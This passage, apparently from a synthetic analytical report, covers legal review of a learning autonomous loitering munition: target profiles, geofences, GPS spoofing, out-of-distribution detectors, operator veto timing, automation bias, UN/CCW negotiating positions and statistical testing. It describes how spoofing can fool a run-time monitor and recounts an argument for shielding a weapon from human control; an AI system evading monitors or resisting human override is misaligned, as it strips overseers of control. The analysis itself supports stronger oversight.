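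The reviewer has to compare the weapon's intended targets with everything that matches its target profile. Moyes notes that a very narrow profile can miss real targets, while a crude one may need stricter limits on where people use the weapon. A weapon that homes in on engine heat might be acceptable where the only vehicles are armoured, but it could cause serious civilian harm on a road with mixed traffic.

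In the example munition, the profile consists of the recognition model and the confidence score required for an attack. Engineers can enforce a limit on target type by freezing both. If the model keeps learning, the profile can grow to include covered tractors while the launch crew's screen still shows "tanks". Moyes suggested that states prohibit systems that could change their own conditions for applying force. This would rule out the developer's original proposal. Read literally, it would also rule out a learned veto, which changes those conditions only by making the munition hold fire more often, so the ban would need an exception for such vetoes.

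Commanders can narrow the target type further by choosing particular objects. According to the UN transcript of the expert group's last day of work, the chair distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have identified themselves, such as one formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. An order to attack one observed column is easier to review than an order to attack any tank, as long as the munition can tell that column from other traffic.

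### Area

The geofence that the run-time monitor enforces is usually a list of map coordinates. The commander should draw it around ground that people have observed, exclude any village, and leave a margin for fragments from a strike near the edge.

A geofence works only if its coordinates are right. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller reportedly changed the battery in a satellite-navigation device, which then displayed its own position instead of the target's. The bomb sent to those coordinates killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. A geofence with wrong coordinates would fail in the same way, even if every component of the munition worked.

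Navigation can also fail in flight. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the munition can estimate its position from its own accelerometers, but a small constant error in measured acceleration, b, produces a position error that grows with the square of the time t:

position error ≈ ½ b t²

A hypothetical acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The monitor's safety margin has to grow at least as fast. If the monitor has to end the mission, it should disarm the warhead before turning the munition back, because a munition with the wrong position estimate may not reach its return point.

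Spoofing is harder to deal with than jamming. The enemy transmits a false signal, and the munition calculates a precise but wrong position. Comparing that position with accelerometer readings and a camera's view of the ground will expose a sudden jump, but a patient enemy may shift the position so slowly that each comparison falls within the normal error. Testers should try this slow shift as well as simple jamming.

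### Duration and number of attacks

The time limit should depend on how long the commander's information stays accurate. If villagers could drive home within 40 minutes, even a munition that can fly for three hours needs a limit well below 40 minutes. An onboard timer can enforce the limit by disarming the munition when time runs out. The timer should keep running through a loss of power, because restarting from zero could leave the munition armed past its limit.

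States have already set legal limits on the rate of this kind of failure. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A reviewer could likewise set a maximum failure rate for a munition's timer, though it would have to be much lower for a 30-minute flight.

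A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm an unnoticed fault can do. The example munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it can't exceed its limit. A reusable drone needs a counter that locks the weapon release once the limit is reached, and the counter must be stored in memory that learning can't alter. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar limit. A munition that scatters smaller target-seeking munitions falls outside the convention's ban only if it carries fewer than ten of them and meets other conditions.

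A counter in each munition limits that munition's attacks but not the unit's total. If a battery launches 50 of the example munitions into the same box, they can make 50 attacks, and they may all attack tractors if they share a learned error. The launch station should therefore count attacks across the unit and stop launching at a total that the commander has set.

### Weather, sensors and civilians

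A reviewer can base the weather limits on the tests, for example by allowing use only in the range of visibility and temperature that testers covered. The launch crew checks the forecast, and the monitor can measure light and image contrast during the flight and end the mission if they fall too low. Vehicles and the ground often reach the same temperature around dawn and dusk, so a tank may almost vanish from a thermal camera's picture. The monitor may also miss a local problem, because the picture as a whole can have good contrast while smoke hides half of the vehicle that the munition is about to attack.

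A limit on civilian presence is the hardest to enforce automatically. The commander can set a maximum based on recent observation, and the crew can refuse to launch if it is exceeded. Once the munition is in the air, the monitor could count civilian vehicles and end the mission if there were too many. But the count would rely on a recognition model, so it would miss a tractor misclassified as a tank. It would also miss people indoors. Barriers, warnings and continued observation from outside the munition matter more here than anything onboard.

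### Staying within tested conditions

An error rate measured in open country in summer is poor evidence of a weapon's error rate in a snowy town, because of distribution shift. At a meeting described in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that a system works within the "design space" its engineers had in mind and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. He also thought nobody could realistically control for every design space.

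The envelope should therefore include only the conditions tested, and only in the combinations tested. Suppose testers flew the munition over snow with uncovered tanks, and over dry ground with tanks under netting. If a reviewer then approves "snow" and "netting" as separate items on a list, the approval also covers netting covered in snow, which nobody has tested.

Engineers cannot list every strange object in advance, so they add detectors of unfamiliar inputs, also called out-of-distribution detectors. The simplest kind blocks an attack if the recognition model's highest confidence score is low. It does little when the model gives a wrong answer a high score. Another kind uses features, the numbers into which the model converts each image. It treats a new image as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of the training images.

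Either way, engineers must choose a threshold. If it is too strict, the munition ignores real tanks, and if it is too loose, the munition accepts unfamiliar objects. Researchers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

Objects that look nothing like the training images are generally easier for a detector to reject than unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. A combine harvester under netting is one of the harder cases because it can look much like a tank under netting.

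Suppose a detector misses two-thirds of unfamiliar farm machines (an invented figure). It will probably prevent fewer than a third of the wrongful attacks on them, because if a machine looks enough like a tank for the recognition model to misclassify it, the detector is also likely to classify it as familiar. No detector of this type will flag a familiar lorry because it now carries flour instead of shells.

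Learning can also weaken the detector. If the detector adds images from the field to its store of familiar ones, the munition gradually becomes able to attack in conditions that nobody tested. If the detector measures features inside a recognition model that is still learning, those features shift and the old threshold no longer reliably separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The detector therefore needs its own frozen model, a frozen set of reference images and a fixed threshold.

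### The exposure sum

A reviewer can estimate how much protection a smaller envelope gives. Suppose that a better model has cut the example munition's chance of wrongly attacking any one civilian vehicle from the 1% used earlier to 0.1%, and that its box contains 15 such vehicles. All these figures are invented.

expected wrongful attacks per flight = number of civilian vehicles × chance of wrongly attacking each

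= 15 × 0.001 = 0.015

This is about 3 wrongful attacks in 200 flights. (The exact figure is 0.0149 per flight, because the munition can attack only once per flight.) A commander who orders one flight may find that risk acceptable, but an army that flies 200 such missions has about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful attack. The reviewer should therefore ask how many flights the army expects to make.

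If the vehicles are evenly spread, halving the area halves the average number of vehicles to 7.5 and the expected number of wrongful attacks to 0.0075 per flight, or 3 per 400 flights. In practice, vehicles gather on roads. If 12 of the 15 are on a road through the northern half, restricting the weapon to that half reduces the risk by only a fifth, while restricting it to the southern half reduces the risk by four-fifths.

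Cutting the flight time often helps less. Suppose five of the 15 vehicles are parked and ten drive through during the 30 minutes. A 15-minute flight would still encounter the five parked vehicles and about five of the others, so the risk would fall by a third.

Learning can cancel these gains. If the munition trains on its own mistakes and its error rate rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the risk in the smaller box is 7.5 × 0.002 = 0.015, the same as the original risk. At 0.004, the risk is twice what it was before the commander halved the area. The envelope would not alert the crew, because the box is still the right size and the geofence still works. A reviewer who approves a larger box because the munition has a low error rate should make that approval conditional on the rate staying low.

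### The ICRC's limits on targets

The ICRC wants states to agree on two limits for all autonomous weapons, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for both in August. The first would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to be used only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

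The argument for the first limit is that a person's legal protection can change within seconds, when a soldier is wounded or tries to surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire the weapons. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, illustrates how recognition could fail. A model trained to find riflemen might learn to detect people holding something long and thin, and the weapon might then attack civilians with umbrellas or crutches.

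On present evidence, the ICRC has the stronger argument, even for places where a defender of these weapons could argue that civilians are not in danger because only enemy fighters are present, such as a trench line in an evacuated area. Fighters in a trench can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and no one has shown publicly that a machine can recognise this reliably.

The second limit deals with objects whose status changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much more stable. The restriction would put armies at a real disadvantage, because they also attack bridges, lorries full of ammunition, and houses that the enemy is firing from. They could still attack these with weapons whose targets are chosen by a person, though perhaps more slowly or at greater risk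 to their own soldiers.

The example munition would satisfy both limits as designed, since its profile describes tanks, but neither limit would correct its tendency to mistake a covered tractor for a tank. Learning could also make it violate the first limit. If crews often stand beside their tanks in the images it learns from, the model may learn to treat people beside a large shape as a sign of a tank, and their presence would then help to trigger an attack. Testers could check for this by adding and removing people in otherwise identical pictures.

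Neither limit was in the draft that states considered in August 2026. The December 2025 version had restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC objected to the removal of this restriction but still considered the August draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. On 3 December, after the Review Conference had ended without a mandate for such negotiations, the ICRC renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

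### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia opposes any additional restriction on these weapons, including both limits. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that even the paragraphs of the elements that use the word "must" do not bind a state beyond its existing obligations.

Israel and the United States made more specific objections to a related clause, which would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from available information, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause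 already required states to use these weapons in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and only reflected existing law.

Israel is right that a commander doesn't break the law merely because something unexpected happens. But proportionality depends on the harm a commander can expect, which nobody can assess without some idea of what the weapon will do. That assessment is harder when the weapon keeps learning after launch. If the American objection is correct, removing the clause left the duty unchanged, so a reviewer can still require evidence that the envelope keeps the munition's effects foreseeable.

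### The UN clause on targets, time and area

In its 2023 report, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group expanded this into a clause in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). There it asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and "number of engagements". The clause did not list weather or civilian presence, which a reviewer also needs to cover.

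The adopted report dropped the June draft's limit on the number of engagements and its clause on effects, according to a comparison by Hankyoreh 21. The other limits in the envelope clause probably remain in some form. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair described one of the provisions on control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, which included limits on targets, duration and scope.

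Hankyoreh 21 also reports that the clause against changing a weapon's mission parameters without human approval was deleted. Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of that clause a few hours before adoption, so the deletion must have come very late. If the magazine's account is right, the elements no longer contain the provision that most directly restrained learning weapons, and a reviewer can't rely on them to keep the approved limits on a weapon's use fixed.

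The elements were never binding, so national reviewers can still require both protections. The reviewer of the example munition should fix the envelope in memory that learning can't alter and cap the number of attacks for the whole unit. If the munitions began to mistake tractors for tanks, the cap would limit the number of wrongful attacks even before anyone noticed the error.

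## Human oversight before and during an attack

A commander can choose an almost empty box for the example munition, but a bus may still drive into the box ten minutes after launch. Someone watching through the munition's camera could stop an attack on the bus if they recognised the mistake in time. They would have to know the weapon well enough to do that, and their knowledge goes out of date as the weapon learns.

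### Where people can intervene

A commander authorises the mission before launch and usually has minutes or hours to decide, which is enough time to ask a lawyer or send a drone to check the target area again. The commander has to know what is in that area and how often the munition makes mistakes in similar places. If the munition has learned since its last test, nobody has measured the current version's error rate.

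People can also approve each target. The munition sends a picture and circles until someone answers, so the time available depends on its fuel and on whether the target drives off. The operator must recognise the object and know what the picture can't show, such as whether a tank's crew wants to surrender. Strictly speaking, a munition that waits for approval is no longer an autonomous weapon. Learning can change what the information on the screen means. If an operator has found that a confidence score of 92% nearly always means a tank, they may go on believing it after the model starts giving tractors the same score.

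Under supervision with a veto, the munition attacks unless the operator stops it, and the operator may have only seconds to do so. To notice that something is wrong, the operator needs to know how the munition normally behaves. If the munition has learned a new approach path, the operator can't easily tell whether the change is an improvement or a fault.

Deactivation ends the mission for one munition or for all of them. No one has to identify a target first, and a ceasefire or a single mistaken strike on a tractor is enough to justify it. The person giving the order must know which munitions are in the air and whether each will fly home or disarm itself where it is. If the munitions share what they learn, a mistake by one is a reason to deactivate them all, and the order has to reach them before the next attack.

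In a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants in a simple online task worked with a simulated AI adviser and learned when to overrule it. The researchers then replaced the adviser with a more accurate version that made mistakes in different situations, and the person and adviser together performed worse. An update that improves the munition's model could likewise make its operator less useful, at least until the operator learns when the new mistakes occur.

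### When a veto is real

A veto works only if the operator has time to use it:

warning time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit

The warning time runs from when the munition selects a target to the last moment it can still break off the attack. Transmission includes sending the picture to the operator and the order back to the munition.

Suppose the example munition has a veto button and gives the operator 12 seconds' warning (all the times here are invented). The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 6 to understand the picture and 3 to decide, and the radio link takes 2. That makes 14 seconds, so the veto arrives 2 seconds too late. If the designers make the munition circle for another 10 seconds before diving, the warning grows to 22 seconds and the operator has time to veto the attack.

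Those 14 seconds are an average, though, so a 14-second warning would come too late for roughly half of all vetoes. The reviewer should base the warning's length on slow responses, for example the time within which tired operators respond in 95% of cases.

One operator may also watch several munitions. Each alert takes the operator 12 seconds to handle. If two alerts arrive together, the second answer reaches its munition after 26 seconds, which is too late even with the longer warning. The unit then needs a second operator, or software that keeps one munition circling until the operator has answered the other's alert.

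A munition that learns to recognise tanks sooner may also dive sooner, giving its operator less warning. The run-time monitor should therefore enforce a minimum warning time that learning can't shorten.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew, after the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the 14 seconds in the example, and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Other faults contributed to the loss, including a probable failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18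 and killed the pilot.

### Undue trust and fatigue

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured it in a simulated drone strike. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say whether one of them had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave random advice, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the advice contradicted their answer, they reversed it 58% of the time in an experiment with 135 people and 67% in another with 423. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately ambiguous and the participants were not weapon crews, so trained operators may well do better.

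Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise helps only up to a point. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with the help of a chatbot, after 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly assigned half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The training didn't remove the problem, though how much it helped is unknown because the trial had no group of untrained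 doctors.

Operators also get worse at watching over time. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The example munition's flight lasts only 30 minutes, but an operator may supervise several flights in a row.

People can become worse at catching a machine's failures when it performs well. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 volunteers a flight simulation with an automated engine monitor that sometimes failed. Volunteers whose monitor's reliability stayed constant caught 33% of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability caught 82%. When volunteers only had to watch the monitor, they caught most of the failures. Workload therefore matters as well as trust, and an operator who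 is also flying a drone or answering the radio is a poor safeguard.

None of these experiments put trained crews in charge of a learning weapon, so their percentages won't apply directly to such crews. Still, they all give a reviewer reason to doubt a developer who assumes that operators will stop every mistake they can.

### When the enemy jams the link

If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a munition that needs approval doesn't attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead with nobody supervising. Designers can remove this difference by making the second kind hold fire unless it has received a signed "link working" signal within the past second or two. The enemy can then stop it by jamming the link. This vulnerability is a real military disadvantage, and avoiding it is the main reason armies want autonomy.

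A tighter envelope can make up for some of the lost supervision. In the earlier invented example, a box with 15 civilian vehicles gave about 0.015 wrongful attacks per flight. Suppose that the link works 90% of the time, that the operator answers in time on 95% of those occasions, and that the operator recognises 60% of the mistakes:

share of wrongful attacks stopped = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51

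Supervision then cuts the expected number to about 0.0073 per flight. If the enemy jams the link completely, the number returns to 0.015. A commander who expects jamming can bring it back down to 0.0073 by choosing a box with about seven civilian vehicles instead of 15. The munition could also be programmed to stay within a small inner box, almost free of traffic, whenever it loses the link.

This substitution works for average outcomes, but it doesn't protect a particular tank crew who climb out with their hands up, because no boundary drawn before launch can account for their surrender.

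### How much control to require

Some campaigners want one rule of meaningful human control for every weapon. Hua's *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) recounts a 2016 proposal by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes that people should make a legal judgement about each attack, so that a weapon could not move from one attack to the next by itself. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) links such control to accountability, arguing that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without it.

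The best reply concerns air defence. Singapore pointed out at the UN expert group's final session that incoming threats may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully (United Nations, 2026, transcript). A rule strict enough to prohibit the example munition near a village could also ban the guns that protect ships from missiles. Loosening the rule to allow those guns might also allow the munition.

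Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose a graded rule to avoid this problem. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
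5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people chose during planning, or in deserts and on the high seas where there are no civilians. Level 4 is only for purely defensive systems. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the area and time are so narrow that every targeting decision can be traced to a person. Loitering and learned decision-making are both strong reasons for more control, so the example munition would need a person to choose each target.

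Armed forces have sometimes reached similar conclusions. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile that could only search for targets on its own. It was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target.

A weakness of the graded rule is that it relies heavily on the word "defensive". The Patriot is a defensive system, yet it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. States would also have to agree on each exception, which would be difficult given that they took three years to produce a non-binding text.

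The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its Directive 3000.09. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" to the UN group in place of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains the American case by comparing a counter-drone system under heavy attack with a loitering munition in a city. The counter-drone system may need less human input at the moment of attack than the loitering munition, and no fixed threshold suits both.

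That is true, but the formula sets no minimum, so almost any weapon can meet it. The same article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation and often did little more than approve it, although Israel's military has rejected such descriptions. Lavender advised people and was not an autonomous weapon, so the case concerns how well human approval works. An overloaded operator can act in good faith and still check almost nothing in 20 seconds. Defenders of the formula can reply that national reviewers are free to set a minimum for each weapon, but this answers the objection only where reviewers set one.

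Hua rejects the assumption behind much of this debate, "the more control, the better". Hua argues that human supervision means little when a learning weapon works too fast and too opaquely for anyone to follow, and that it may even do harm. In Hua's example, a weapon plans a strike expected to kill ten civilians, and a supervisor overrides it in favour of a target that looks more lawful but is a worse choice. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, so in such a case it would favour shielding the weapon from human control. Hua would instead require that the weapon's compliance with IHL be at least reasonably predictable, and as predictable as feasible.

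Control is valuable only if it reduces harm, as this argument holds, and the automation-bias experiments support doubts about supervisors. But the example assumes that the weapon's estimate is correct. Hua's model for such a weapon is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed human players. Go has fixed rules and a certain result after every game, while a munition may never get confirmation of whether it hit a tank or a bus. The supervisor in the example also redirects the strike. An operator who can only stop an attack can't choose a worse target, although the munition might select one later in the flight. A person who learns that a target is civilian also has a legal duty to cancel the attack if they can, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately removing the means to do so.

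Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a further objection. They want human control partly so that a moral agent makes the decision to kill, and no error rate, however low, meets that requirement. Engineering tests will not settle disagreement about this requirement.

The graded rule is the most useful of the four for reviewers because it sets a minimum but still varies with the weapon and its surroundings. The legal scholar Peter Margulies, whose work Hua discusses, adds that whether human input protects civilians or endangers them is an empirical question. Reviewers should therefore measure what an operator contributes. Where the operator has no time for a real veto, they should demand a tighter envelope instead of counting a nominal veto as a control.

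### The UN wording on judgement and control

The expert group's draft as of December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Earlier that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states whether people could exercise this control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. The question remained contentious throughout the discussions.

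At the final session the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript shows that the word order mattered to states. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. Greece preferred the original wording but could accept the new one. Bangladesh feared that allowing control "directly or indirectly" would make human involvement remote or procedural. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, because this seemed to require constant control.

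The ICRC took a position between these views, saying that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. Türkiye saw no new legal standard in the text and stated for the record that the wording doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of use, according to another United Nations transcript.

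A reviewer therefore can't cite the phrase as requiring a live veto. The ICRC's reading is more useful because its test is whether users can anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects. A commander whose knowledge of the munition predates its last month of learning would have trouble anticipating those effects, whatever controls the operator has.

### What a reviewer can specify and check

The interface should show the picture that led the munition to select its target, the model version, the time left for a veto and whether the link is working. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive information they can understand and an account of why the machine proposes an attack. Hua warns that such explanations leave things out and take time to read. If an explanation adds 4 seconds to the 14 in the earlier example, the reviewer must count those seconds too. Testers can time operators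 with and without the explanation, and check whether it helps them catch more mistakes.

After each update, operators should practise on cases where the new version behaves differently from the old one, especially those where it makes new mistakes. The launch station can be set to block operators from supervising a version until they have passed a test on it. If retraining operators takes half a day, a unit that installs an update every day will lose half its operators' working time, so the reviewer should ask whether the planned pace of updates is realistic. Operators can't be retrained on changes the weapon learns during flight, which is another reason to keep such learning out of target recognition.

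Workload limits should cover the number of munitions per operator, the length of a shift and any other duties. Reviewers can base them on exercises in which several alerts arrive together near the end of a shift. Hua recommends testing a learning weapon with different operators in each battlefield scenario, which would show whether the results depend on a few unusually good operators.

The number of vetoes alone is a poor measure of oversight. An operator who vetoes none of 200 attacks may have a munition that selects targets well, or may have stopped paying attention. Testers can tell the difference by planting known mistakes, such as a covered tractor labelled as a tank, among correct targets in an exercise. They should record how many mistakes the operators stop in time and how many correct attacks they stop, because an operator who vetoes everything would also stop every mistake.

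These exercises need to be large. If operators stop 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 68%. The planted mistakes should also be rare, because operators who expect one in every other picture will be far more alert than those who have just watched fifty correct attacks.

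## Testing required before approval

An operator catches only some of a weapon's mistakes, so the reviewer also needs to know how often the weapon makes them and whether its automatic safeguards work when nobody is watching. Testers must measure this separately for each legally relevant function. For the example munition, they must measure how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, how often it misclassifies an ambulance, whether it ever leaves its box, and how reliably it breaks off when people appear. A munition that finds 95% of tanks could still fail on any of these.

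### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the developer wants to show that the munition mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. One trial is one pass over one civilian vehicle. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a munition completes 2,995 trials without an error, statisticians would state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.001. This means that a munition with an error rate of 0.001 or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The 95% is not the probability that this particular munition's error rate is below 0.001.

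Errors during the test raise the number of trials needed:

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Testers should choose a row and a column before they start. If they plan for no errors, see one, and then keep testing until the results look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a developer submits 20 versions that each have an error rate of exactly 0.001, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 2,995-trial test by luck. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions failed before this one passed, and whether the developer had seen the test pictures.

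The assumption that testers are most likely to break is that trials are independent. Suppose they take 100 pictures of each of 30 tractors, or 3,000 in all. If the model recognises a tractor in one picture, it will probably recognise the same tractor in the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between pictures of the same tractor (an invented figure), a standard correction divides the 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. A test with no errors then rules out only error rates above about 5%, whereas 3,000 independent trials would have ruled out rates above 0.1%. Pictures of 30 more tractors would be far more useful to the reviewer than 3,000 more pictures of the same ones.

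The trials also have to cover the whole operating envelope. An envelope with four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and three levels of disguise has 36 combinations. If testers spread 2,995 trials evenly across them, each combination gets about 83, and 83 trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 3.5% for that combination. Ruling out error rates above 0.1% for every combination would take nearly 108,000 trials. The reviewer can instead shrink the envelope or concentrate the trials where errors are most likely or would kill the most people. An average error rate across all 36 combinations is useful only if the army will use the munition in the same mixture of conditions as the testers did.

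### Testing the safeguards

A monitor may have nothing to do for hundreds of flights, so a long record of safe flying is weak evidence that it works. Testers have to create occasions on which it must act, and count those. They can replace the munition's learned controller with a program written to cross the boundary any way it can. They can also cut power to the timer, feed the navigation system a slowly drifting position, and put people beside the target in the last seconds before a dive. If the monitor acts correctly on 299 independent occasions without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

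Multiplying the monitor's failure rate by the controller's gives the rate of boundary crossings only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. In that case, if the controller heads for the boundary on one flight in ten and the monitor fails one time in 100, the munition should cross the boundary on one flight in 1,000. But a false satellite signal can lead the controller out of the box and also make the monitor register the munition as still inside. The most informative tests disrupt whatever the two share, such as a sensor, a clock or a power supply.

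Shut-offs need testing from end to end, because a button that sends the right signal in a laboratory may still leave the warhead armed if the signal arrives late. Testers should measure the time from the order to confirmation that the warhead is safe, jam the radio for part of that time, and report the slowest results as well as the average.

### Testing a weapon that will keep learning

All these calculations assume that p stays the same during and after the test, which is reasonable for a frozen model in familiar conditions. But a model that learns in the field has new parameters, and possibly a new error rate, after each change. With 15 civilian vehicles in its box, the invented figure used earlier, the munition would need about 200 flights to complete 2,995 trials. Under the developer's original proposal, the model could have changed 200 times by then. A slightly altered model will often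 behave much like its predecessor, but the formula does not account for this similarity. Nor is the similarity guaranteed. The thermal drone detector that Nguyen and colleagues retrained lost most of its ability after a tiny change in its parameters.

Testers can instead treat the learning process as the thing under test. A single trial then becomes a whole history of learning:

1. Start with the model that is up for approval.
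2. Give it a simulated series of missions as long as the army will allow it to learn.
3. Save frozen copies at several points along the way.
4. Run the full set of tests on every copy, including those on protected objects.
5. Start again with different terrain, traffic, weather, enemy behaviour and order of events.

The intermediate copies are necessary because performance can rise and then fall, as it did when Sójka and colleagues' model labelled its own data. If the longest history in the test covers a month, the approval should not allow two months of learning.

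Testers can then apply the same table to whole histories. If 299 independent histories all end with an acceptable model, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such histories end with an unacceptable one. Testing each final model to an error rate of 0.1% takes another 2,995 trials, or about 900,000 for all 299 models, not counting the intermediate copies. A computer can run that many trials on recorded or simulated pictures, but no army could carry out that many test flights.

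Reviewers should ask for the spread of results as well as the mean. Suppose that nine munitions have an error rate of 0.05% and a tenth has 5%. Their average is about 0.5%, which describes none of them, and the tenth is far more likely than the others to attack tractors. Testers should also run all the final models on the same scenes and count how often they disagree, since Hussing and colleagues found in reinforcement learning that models with similar scores can behave differently.

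Even 299 test histories without a failure give little protection against an enemy, because they sample what usually happens, and an enemy will look for the one history in 1,000 that teaches the munition to ignore tanks or attack buses. Some of the histories must therefore come from people who know the learning algorithm and are trying to corrupt it. If they fail, testers can't calculate an error rate from the result, because nobody can say how representative the attempts were.

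A learned veto needs much less of this testing, because the frozen model underneath limits what the weapon can attack. If learning can add targets, testers need the whole programme above. That programme will give them good evidence about ordinary histories but much weaker evidence about hostile ones.

### Simulation

Most of these trials can only happen in a simulator, so their value depends on how closely its results match reality. Simulated netting may hang too neatly, or every simulated tractor may have the same shade of paint. If developers trained the model in the same simulator, it may also have learned quirks of the graphics, which would raise its test scores.

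To validate a simulator, engineers repeat some of its missions with real aircraft and vehicles. They should write down the predicted result before each flight, so that nobody can adjust the simulator afterwards and claim that it predicted the result correctly. These tests can quickly show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose it predicts an error rate of 0.1% and the munition makes three errors in 300 real passes. If the prediction were right, the chance of at least three errors would be only about 1 in 280. It is harder to show that the simulator is right, because no errors in 300 real passes is consistent with a rate of 0.1% but also with one of 0.9%.

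Testers can get round this by validating the simulator in conditions where it predicts frequent errors. If it predicts that the munition will misidentify 20% of harvesters under wet netting, 100 real passes should produce somewhere between 12 and 28 errors. Fifty errors, or none, would show that the simulator models wet netting badly. A match doesn't prove that its predictions of rare errors are right, but it gives the reviewer some reason to trust them, and an army can afford the test.

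### The X-62A flights

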